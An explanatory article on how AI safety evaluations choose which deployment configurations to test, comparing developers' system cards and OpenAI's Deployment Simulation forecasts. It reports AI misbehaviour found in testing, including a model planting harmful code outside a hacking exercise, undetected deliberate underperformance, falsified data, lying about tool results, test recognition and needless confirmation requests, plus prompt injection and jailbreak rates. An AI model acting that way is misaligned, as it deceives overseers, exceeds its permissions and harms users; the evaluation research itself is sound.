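# Choosing which deployment configurations to test in AI safety evaluations

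## What a deployment configuration is, and why not all can be tested

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to write replies to the text it receives. The company that trains it, called the developer, usually deploys one model in many places at once. Before release, developers and outside testers run safety evaluations, which check whether the model gives help it should refuse or takes harmful actions. Each test runs the model in one deployment configuration, which is the full set of conditions it operates under: the language, the product, the instructions and software around the model, the tools it can use, the settings that control how it writes, and the length of the conversation. People will use the model in far more configurations than anyone can test, so testers have to choose among them, and they disagree about how.

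### One model in three settings

The same model might be deployed in three places. The first is the developer's own chat app, where a user asks in English whether two medicines are safe to take together. The developer wrote the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), and the developer's filters check both the question and the answer.

A phone company in Kenya, the deployer, has built a customer-service bot on the same model. In the system prompt, the company tells the model to handle billing questions, stay polite and avoid promising refunds. The developer may never read this prompt. Customers write in Swahili, often with English mixed in. This arrangement is ordinary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's system as its example of deployment.

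Suppose a programmer starts a coding agent that can read and change files, run commands and reach the internet. A program called a scaffold passes each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step, perhaps two hundred times in a row. A scaffold is the part of the software that runs a model through several steps or splits a task among several model calls. The scaffold, the system prompt and any filters make up the wrapper, which is everything that surrounds the model in a product.

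The three settings use the same model weights but have little else in common. A bad answer in the chat app is text that a person may or may not act on, while a bad step by the coding agent can delete a folder.

### What varies

Some dimensions of a configuration have a short list of values. Others have no list at all, because somebody writes them freely.

| Dimension | Examples | How many values |
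|---|---|---|
| Language and script | English; Swahili; Hindi in Latin letters | Thousands of languages; open-ended once dialects and mixtures count |
| Product | Chat app; programming interface; coding agent | Few for the developer's own; open-ended for deployers' |
| System prompt | None; one line; ten pages of company policy | Unbounded (free text) |
| Tools | Web search; file access; payments | Finite for a fixed list, but each new tool doubles the combinations |
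| Scaffold | One reply; a loop of steps; several models in a team | Unbounded (it is code) |
| Sampling settings | Temperature; reasoning effort | A few effort levels; temperature is a continuous scale |
| Conversation length | One message; two hundred | Finite, up to the model's limit on text, though what fills the earlier messages is not |
| Safety filters | On; off; a deployer's own | Few for the developer's own; open-ended for deployers' |

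The options in the language row are hard to count. More than 7,000 spoken languages exist, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The brief says dialects, changes of script and messages that mix languages can also alter a model's behaviour. Many of the 7,000 are low-resource languages, which have little text available for training or testing a model.

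Sampling settings affect how software chooses each fragment of a model's output. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software draws one of them. Temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely fragment, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four combinations of these settings for each base model, from one with a low temperature of 0.4 to one with a temperature of 1.3, labelled "Chaos". This gives 61 model configurations before any other factor is varied.

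Even with all these settings held the same, a model can behave differently depending on which company's computers run it, since providers may limit how much text it can take in or store its numbers less precisely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks testers to record the provider too in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It adds that replies vary between identical runs even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests.

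### How a safety evaluation works

In a basic safety evaluation, testers write a set of prompts, or tasks if the model can act, and send them to the model in a fixed configuration. A judge marks each response safe or unsafe against a written standard. The failure rate is the share marked unsafe, so 30 unsafe responses out of 1,000 give a failure rate of 3%.

AILuminate, a public benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, is a full-scale example of the procedure. Its official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). The standard for judging responses matters as much as the prompts. For example, a response may contain information about violent crime, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse committing it. Some prompts imitate a user who asks for the harmful thing outright, and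 others imitate one who knows a little about safety training and adds a cover story, such as being a safety researcher. Each test is one message and one reply, so the benchmark does not cover hazards that build up over a long conversation.

A panel of model judges (language models that grade another model's responses) marks the 12,000 replies, and people rate only a small portion to check the panel. In its guide, the International Network likewise tells testers to compare any model judge with human judgements on a representative sample. The Frontier Model Forum wants that check repeated for each language and cultural context, so every new language adds the cost of qualified people as well as computing.

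Testing an agent requires different materials but mostly the same logic. The prompt becomes a task with files and tools, and the judge has to inspect what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, call the resources a tester gives a model during a test "affordances" and recommend varying them from almost none to everything that might be relevant. Other evaluations have people interact with the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ran a pilot programme that combined model testing, red teaming (in which people try to make a system fail) and field testing. The programme drew on both expert annotators and the testers' own impressions.

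A failure in any of these tests is solid evidence that the model can fail that way, but a clean result is weaker evidence that it won't. Grey and Segerie point out that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and the research agenda *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. The strength of a clean result is a statistical question that depends on the number of tests and how testers chose them.

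### The bare model and the finished product

Testers can send prompts directly to the model or through the product that people will use. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

The two tests can give quite different failure rates. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a bare model gives 40 unsafe responses to 1,000 English prompts, and that a filter in the product blocks 36 of them. The bare model's failure rate is 4%, and the product's is 0.4%. Now suppose that the model does equally badly in Swahili, but the filter learned mostly from English and blocks only 10 of the 40. The product's failure rate in Swahili is then 3%. A tester who saw only the product's results could not tell whether the model or the filter had caused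 the increase. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately because a drop in safety outside English may come from the model, the filters or both, and each needs a different fix.

However, a product test goes out of date quickly. Under AILuminate's rules, a company that advertises a result must keep the system prompt, the model's weights and the safety features as they were in the test. Anyone who adds a new system prompt must present the system as untested. Read literally, this means the Kenyan phone company's bot becomes untested every time somebody edits its instructions. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a 2026 study of how wrappers affect safety scores, similarly recommends evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold together as one system.

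### Counting the configurations

The arithmetic shows how quickly this becomes impossible. Suppose a developer sets aside everything unbounded, fixes one system prompt and one scaffold for each product, and counts only 40 languages, 5 products, 4 levels of reasoning effort, 3 conversation lengths and 10 tools. A deployer can switch each tool on or off, so the tools alone allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. The total is

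$$40 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}457{,}600$$

configurations. At 1,000 prompts each, a full test needs about 2.5 billion responses. With AILuminate's 12,000 prompts it needs over 29 billion. An eleventh tool doubles either figure, and replacing the 40 languages with 7,000 gives 430 million configurations.

Human review is an obstacle as well as computing power. If people spent a minute checking each of just 1% of the 2.5 billion responses, the work would take one person roughly 200 years full-time. These figures also assume a fixed system prompt, which is the dimension deployers change most freely.

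The count of 2.4 million overstates the problem, because many of the combinations will never have a user and many others probably behave alike. If each change shifted the failure rate by the same amount regardless of the other settings, a developer could start from one baseline and change one setting at a time: 39 other languages, 4 other products, 3 other effort levels, 2 other lengths and 10 tools. With the baseline, that makes 59 configurations, or 59,000 responses, which is feasible. But this approach can miss interactions, such as a filter that works in Swahili and works with web search but fails when a Swahili user asks about a web page. Grey and Segerie call the growth in test cases a "combinatorial explosion". How much of that growth a tester can safely ignore depends on how common such interactions are, which can't be determined by counting configurations.

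Whatever the tester does, a large remainder stays. The untested tail is the many configurations, each rarely used, that no safety test has covered.

### Exposure, failure and severity

Deciding which parts of the tail matter requires some notion of risk. Ghosh and colleagues follow the OECD in defining risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. For choosing configurations it helps to split the probability in two:

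$$\text{risk} = \text{exposure} \times \text{probability of failure} \times \text{severity}$$

Exposure is the number of people or conversations that encounter the hazard. The probability of failure is the chance that the model fails in one such conversation, and severity is how much harm a failure does. Here are the three earlier settings with invented numbers, where severity is relative to a typical failure in the English chat app.

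| Setting | Conversations a day | Failure rate | Failures a day | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat app | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Swahili service bot | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Coding agent | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

The most popular setting comes last here, but the order could easily change. If the Swahili bot's failure rate were 0.1%, it would score 2 and fall well below the chat app. A developer usually has reasonable figures for traffic on its own products, but it can learn the failure rate only by testing or by monitoring its products after release, and severity is partly a matter of judgement.

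### Accidents and attacks

The formula works best for accidental failures, which arise from ordinary use. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding assistants, describes an agent that changed core configuration files despite explicit instructions not to modify existing code, after which the machine would not start. The number of such accidents rises roughly in proportion to the number of similar sessions.

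When someone is seeking forbidden help from a model, a configuration's exposure depends on its probability of failure, because the attacker looks for configurations that fail. The attacker can try one after another until a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to comply, works. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) rewrote ordinary test prompts as known jailbreaks and found that unsafe responses across eight downloadable models rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. A language with almost no ordinary users can still attract attackers if the model is more likely to comply in it.

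The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. A person in distress who rewords a question about self-harm until the model answers is, in a sense, searching for a failure, but is not an attacker. AILuminate imitates "malicious or vulnerable" users for much the same reason.

### Three views of what to test

One view is that tests should reflect common use. The usual method is traffic-weighted sampling, which draws test cases in proportion to how often each kind of use occurs, so that the measured failure rate resembles the one users will encounter. The title of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes this goal.

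People who choose tests by threat start with the harm. They ask who might cause it or what chain of mistakes might lead to it, and they test the configurations where the attempt or the mistakes seem most likely to end in harm, even if few people use those configurations. The Frontier Model Forum's brief takes this approach to weapons and hacking risks.

Others doubt that any choice of tests will cover enough of the tail. They would restrict what a model can do in untested configurations, for instance by withholding tools, and monitor its use after release. A developer can combine all three approaches, but money and staff spent on one are not available for the others.

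Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a model that is safe in English is nearly always safe in Swahili, and adding a scaffold changes little, then tests of common uses also cover many rare ones. If safety carries over poorly, testers need another way to find the weak spots, and it is unclear whether they can do so with threat models. It is also unclear how much testers can infer about other configurations from a sample with no failures, and whether the number of users is a fair measure of exposure. Restriction and monitoring are difficult in practice because the developer has to notice failures inside software that it neither runs nor sees.

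## What developers report testing

Most of what outsiders know about developers' safety tests comes from system cards, which some companies call model cards. A developer publishes one when it releases a model and reports results for each hazard. The deployment configuration behind a result is often in a sentence about method or a note under a table, and it can differ between tests in the same card.

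The table below compares two long, recent system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser limits on biology and hacking and is available only to vetted customers.

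| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Seven for single harmful requests; none named for longer conversations | None named for the main benchmark |
| Products and system prompts | Programming interface (API) with no system prompt; the claude.ai chat app with a near-final one | Varies by test; some leave out the standard prompt, and one compares results with and without rules on asking permission |
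| Tools and scaffolds | Coding agent, control of a computer, web browser | Chat plugins, the Codex coding agent, browser and workplace software |
| Conversation length | One message; longer conversations with a simulated user | Real conversations; longer ones with simulated users and attackers |
| Safety filters | Off in tests of harmful requests; on in some outside hacking tests | Off in the main benchmark; protections for under-18s on in tests for those users |

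These are safety tests only. Anthropic also runs multilingual capability benchmarks, but a model that answers exam questions well in Hindi won't necessarily refuse a harmful request in Hindi.

### Languages and system prompts

Anthropic sent single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, across 16 policy areas. *Section 8*, an independent summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists the same seven languages. Anthropic doesn't explain the choice where it lists the languages. Number of speakers can't be the only criterion, because the list includes Korean but not Spanish, which has more speakers.

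The headline result pools all seven languages. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.53% of the time, a failure rate of 0.47%. The pooled figure would be the same if one language had a failure rate of about 3.3% and the other six had no failures, assuming each language had the same number of prompts.

OpenAI doesn't name any languages in its description of Astra's main benchmark. When it explained this type of benchmark in the GPT-5 card, it said that the conversations cover "multiple languages". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* links to a list of the languages that ChatGPT supports, but a language's presence on that list doesn't mean that anyone has run a safety test in it.

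System prompts made a large difference to Anthropic's results. Through the API with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of single harmful requests, about eleven times the rate on claude.ai. Many of the failures involved illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail about a closely related one. Anthropic says it deliberately grades these responses strictly, and that many of those it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use. It encourages companies that build on the API to put safety instructions in their own prompts.

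A deployer's prompt can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts with instructions to state falsehoods, when it judged the harm to be low. A deployment like the Kenyan phone company's bot could therefore behave worse than the result with no prompt suggests. The claude.ai result isn't a good estimate for the bot either, because the bot doesn't have the claude.ai prompt.

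OpenAI measured the effect of instructions by running models in realistic email, browsing and sales software, with and without a policy that tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, the policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Developers therefore cannot assume that the benefit of a wrapper such as this policy will hold for the next model.

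### Long conversations and tools

For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's goals and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A new set on political influence operations has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. The simulated user reveals the deceptive purpose gradually, and some requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or sorting posts.

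Results from long conversations can differ greatly from single-message results. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.30% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14 points) of longer conversations on the subject. On claude.ai, the figure for longer conversations was 94%. A developer that ran only the single-message test would have seen almost no problem. The two tests use different material and grading, however, so conversation length alone doesn't account for the gap.

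OpenAI also uses simulated users for its mental health tests, but it reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, whereas Anthropic reports the share of conversations with no failure. If a model writes 20 replies in a conversation and one is unsafe, it scores 95% on that conversation by OpenAI's method and zero by Anthropic's, so the two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

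An average over several tools can also hide poor results on one of them. One risk for agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarizes the company's cards, reports how often attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model. The overall rate was 7.1%, but it was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use, and 24.4% for operating a computer through its screen. A developer could lower the overall rate just by including more coding tasks.

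### Google, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* includes an automated safety test across "multiple languages". Google reports its automated results as changes from the previous model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. The difference on the main text test was 0.10 percentage points. Readers can't work out the failure rate without the starting point, since the same difference could separate 0.2% from 0.1% or 20.1% from 20%. Google's *Model cards* page includes newer cards, such as one for Gemini 4 Argon that Google updated on 13 October 2026.

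xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a model that can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. Unless the card notes otherwise, xAI tested the single agent, and it gives no reason for this default where it states it. The multi-agent mode is a scaffold that xAI offers to users, so the company could test it far more easily than a deployer's private software. xAI also says the model supports a variety of major languages, but this describes the product rather than the tests.

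Meta is harder to compare. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on a personal website, places the documents for Meta's Muse Spark in a recent phase of safety reporting, with explicit thresholds, scorecards and external evaluations, but it doesn't establish which languages, prompts or tools Meta used in its tests.

Outside groups have tried to grade what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers in July 2025 in its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. For biological and chemical risks, it credited Anthropic with a high level of detail and more than ten evaluations, rated Google DeepMind's level of detail as moderate, and found nothing for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its November edition also noted details of the test setup, such as whether a model could run code. These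 grades reward disclosure, so a company can do well by thoroughly describing a test it ran in only one configuration.

### The reasons developers give

OpenAI chose its main benchmark for difficulty. Models scored so well on the older set that it no longer measured progress, so the company built a new one from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on the new set do not represent average traffic. To estimate error rates in average traffic, it began testing models on conversations typical of recent use, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It calls this method Deployment Simulation.

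Selecting for difficulty can also pick up grading mistakes. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's poor score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

OpenAI switches off its system-level safeguards in these tests to check that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough without them. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to find out what the model is capable of, and Fable 5.1 to find out what the general public will experience. For the tests of harmful requests, though, Anthropic turned off the extra production safeguards for both.

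Developers base some tests on threats, real use or past incidents. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new methods of attack. For Haiku 5.5, it based 600 election requests on patterns in real use. OpenAI designed one test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that centred on very hard hacking exercises. The test gives the model similar exercises in which a tempting but forbidden shortcut is available.

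Developers also test less when they think a model adds little risk beyond what they have already assessed. Because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier, Anthropic gave it only automated biology tests and omitted those with human experts and participants. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same weights but uses more computing power per answer. In 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI had issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and that Google planned a fuller report once per model family. One critic objected that versions with extra training for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model they come from.

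The argument from lesser capability is reasonable for weapons tests, because if a stronger model can't design a new pathogen, a weaker one from the same company probably can't either. The argument works badly for other kinds of safety. Anthropic reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 but only 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5, a much more capable model.

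### Testing the strongest setup

Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon or break into a protected system. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, is built around capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without additional mitigations. Testers therefore give the model tools and many attempts rather than imitating ordinary use, and they often use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

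Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including helpful-only ones. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in hacking, so the company used the highest score that any snapshot achieved in each area.

Extra attempts make a rare success likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

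$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success ($p$), the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100. In OpenAI's hardest jailbreak tests, Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

Developers hope that a result from the strongest configuration will limit how dangerous the model could be in all the weaker ones. Let $c(x)$ be the most dangerous work that a model can do in configuration $x$, and let $x^*$ be the tested configuration. If $c(x) \le c(x^*)$ for every configuration that users can reach, and $c(x^*)$ is below the danger threshold, then none of those configurations crosses the threshold. One test could then cover millions of configurations. This is plausible in many cases. For example, a model that can't complete an attack in English, with good tools and no refusals, is unlikely to complete it in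 Swahili without tools.

The limit that a test establishes holds only if $x^*$ really is the strongest setup, so it would not cover a better scaffold that a deployer builds later. On one automated test of AI research skills, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. In an internal survey, some employees thought the model might already be able to do a junior researcher's work with good enough scaffolding, though none thought it could with the scaffolds available then or soon.

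Attackers can also combine models. In tests of Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards, testers hid the target and overall aim from the model and asked it only for harmless-looking pieces of work. Four of 10 sessions ended with a working exploit, in each case because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable, so the extra danger may be small. Still, testing one model by itself, even with every tool available, may miss the strongest setup.

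A model might also deliberately underperform during a test. When told to, Astra could do this in ways that OpenAI's specialised monitors did not catch. This is not evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it weakens any upper limit on capability inferred from a low score.

A high score in the strongest setup can be hard to interpret too. According to *Section 8*, Mythos Preview's helpful-only version completed 59.5% of a simulated voter-suppression campaign, while the fully trained version refused from the start and completed almost none of it. The 59.5% figure shows what could happen if the refusals failed, so it is not a forecast for the version that people use.

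None of this puts a limit on a model's tendency to misbehave. Capability mostly rises as testers add tools, time and better instructions, so testers can reasonably speak of a strongest setup. Misbehaviour can't be ranked this way, and a small change in the instructions can greatly raise or lower it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as planting harmful code in open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model was just as capable in both versions. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and the institute says it doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

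Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a research task, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

Helpful-only versions are even less suitable for studying tendencies, because they lack the refusal training that strongly shapes how the released model behaves. OpenAI likewise warns that finding no violations in its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions doesn't establish how the model will behave in other settings.

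### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic lists it among the regimes its compliance framework covers. The code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, covers evaluation scope in its requirements on elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to bring out what a model can do.

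Those requirements cover both strong and realistic setups. Developers have to match the skill and resources of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They also have to match the context in which they expect people to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tool access.

A developer can meet the context requirement fairly easily for its own products. Anthropic can run Claude Code with its real prompt and tools, and OpenAI can do the same with Codex. For a deployer's product, the developer can reproduce only the parts of the wrapper it knows about.

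## The case for testing the most common uses

Supporters of traffic-weighted sampling want developers to estimate directly, before a release, how often ordinary users will run into a failure. Hard prompts and tests of the strongest setup don't show this.

The argument is strongest for accidents. If one setting has a thousandth of another's traffic, its failure rate must be a thousand times higher to cause as many accidents. Differences that large are possible, but a tester needs evidence before assuming one. Without that evidence, the best guess is that most accidental failures happen in the settings that account for most of the use.

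With a representative sample, testers also don't need to list every configuration. If rarely used configurations together make up 20% of a product's traffic, a random sample of 100,000 conversations will include about 20,000 from them. The sample provides little information about any single configuration, but it measures the average failure rate across all of them, including the rare ones.

### Operational profiles

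John Musa, a manager at Bell Labs, took up a similar problem in software engineering in 1973. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) propose drawing tests from an operational profile, which lists a program's inputs and how often each one occurs. If testers choose inputs at random in those proportions, the failure rate in testing should match the rate users later experience.

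In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa uses the example of Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T call-forwarding service. Fax calls made up 17% of its use, so they got 17% of the 500 test cases, or 85. Suppose there are two invented faults, one that ruins one fax call in 50 and another that ruins one in 50 runs of a database check that accounts for 0.1% of operations. Over 100,000 operations, the first fault causes 340 failures and the second causes 2. With 85 fax tests, the testers have about an 82% chance of finding the first fault. They will run the database check once at most, so they will probably miss the second.

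Testing the most common uses makes sense for a team with little time. Musa (1993) observes in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations have already had the most testing. Poore and Trammell (1999) add in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems* that any failures the testers find will be frequent ones, so repairing them improves reliability the most.

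But emergency calls might depend on the database check. Poore and Trammell warn that critical, rarely used features need special attention, and Musa also adjusted his test frequencies for critical operations. So the method's developers did not think frequency of use alone should determine what to test.

Musa reports that AT&T used his approach on two releases of an office telephone switchboard, and that customers' problem reports fell by a factor of ten while system testing took half as long. He had a stake in the method, since he taught and consulted on it. The approach also included other changes, such as setting reliability targets, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the operational profile.

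A telephone service has a short list of operations, but nobody could list every kind of message a chatbot might receive and give each one a probability. A developer that keeps records of past conversations doesn't need such a list, because it can draw its tests from the records.

### Why hand-picked tests give the wrong rates

Suppose that a share $w_i$ of traffic is of type $i$, and that the model fails on a fraction $f_i$ of it. The failure rate that users encounter is

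$$F = \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

A hand-picked test has its own shares, $v_i$, so it measures $\sum_i v_i f_i$ instead. The two figures generally differ unless the shares match or the model fails equally often on everything.

Developers know that a set of hard prompts exaggerates the failure rate, but it can also mislead them about whether a new model will be safer in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the study in which OpenAI's researchers tested their version of representative sampling, includes an example. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe responses about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on OpenAI's hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real ChatGPT traffic. Both measurements could be correct if the new model was worse at the hard cases and better at the ordinary ones.

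Because OpenAI's hard prompts come from older models' failures, they may also miss a new kind of failure entirely.

Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. The researchers gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Much of this difference came from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. But in tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

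This last advantage comes from using real conversations, whether or not they are common. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), acknowledges that many of the company's traditional tests also draw on real traffic and avoid the problem.

### How Deployment Simulation works

In outline, Deployment Simulation replays old conversations with a new model:

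1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team adds any it finds to its list, fixes the instructions for a model judge on each behaviour, and counts how often each one occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
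5. If OpenAI releases the model, the team runs the same judges on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

If a user discusses a mortgage with the current model and asks for the total interest in a third message, the new model receives all three messages and the current model's first two replies, and writes only the third reply. The current model has therefore already influenced the conversation, and the method also can't capture how the user would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

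The fifth step is unusual. Later events could contradict a forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 replies, but not a reported 2% failure rate on the developer's own hard prompts. Outsiders can hold the developer to its forecast if it publishes both the forecast and the observed failure rate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven involved unsafe or forbidden content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

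The team filed its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, which protects the forecasts from hindsight. But the main analysis uses the revised forecasts, which came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

### How accurate the forecasts were

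The best-known result is about predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's hard prompts. These percentages cover only nine kinds of forbidden content over three launches, because the hard prompts test nothing else, though The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* gives them right after mentioning the 20 behaviours. For all the tracked behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

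The simulation's lead over the hard prompts is smaller than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were on extremism, where no model failed any of those prompts. The researchers counted each tie as an error, which is reasonable because a test that every model passes can't predict a change. But harder extremism prompts might have avoided the ties. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 on large changes and the hard prompts score 7. On changes of any size, they score 17 and 16 out of 24.

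A rate is harder to forecast than a direction. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that really occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would be about 15 or about 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than this and some were much worse:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
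| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. A developer that saw this forecast before release could have tried to fix the problem. In each of the last three rows, the simulation forecast a fall, but the rate rose.

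Anyone can also forecast, without testing the new model, that it will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Deployment Simulation did not beat this rule overall. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave no evidence that it was better (p = 0.66). The rule was hard to beat partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's.

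Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better forecast for 8. These are the changes a developer most wants to know about, and a forecast of no change will miss all of them. But the researchers could identify those 11 only afterwards. Before release, a developer doesn't know whether a forecast change is real or a simulation error, and because some forecasts are badly wrong, it is hard to act on any of them.

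The simulation did better than rate estimates from the hard prompts on 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). The researchers had found and corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the hard prompts look better, and the researchers say the result should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

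To find out why such errors happened, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Apart from chance, any gap between the replayed and real rates must come from differences between the test environment and the product. They then compared those results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure the effect of changes in users' conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

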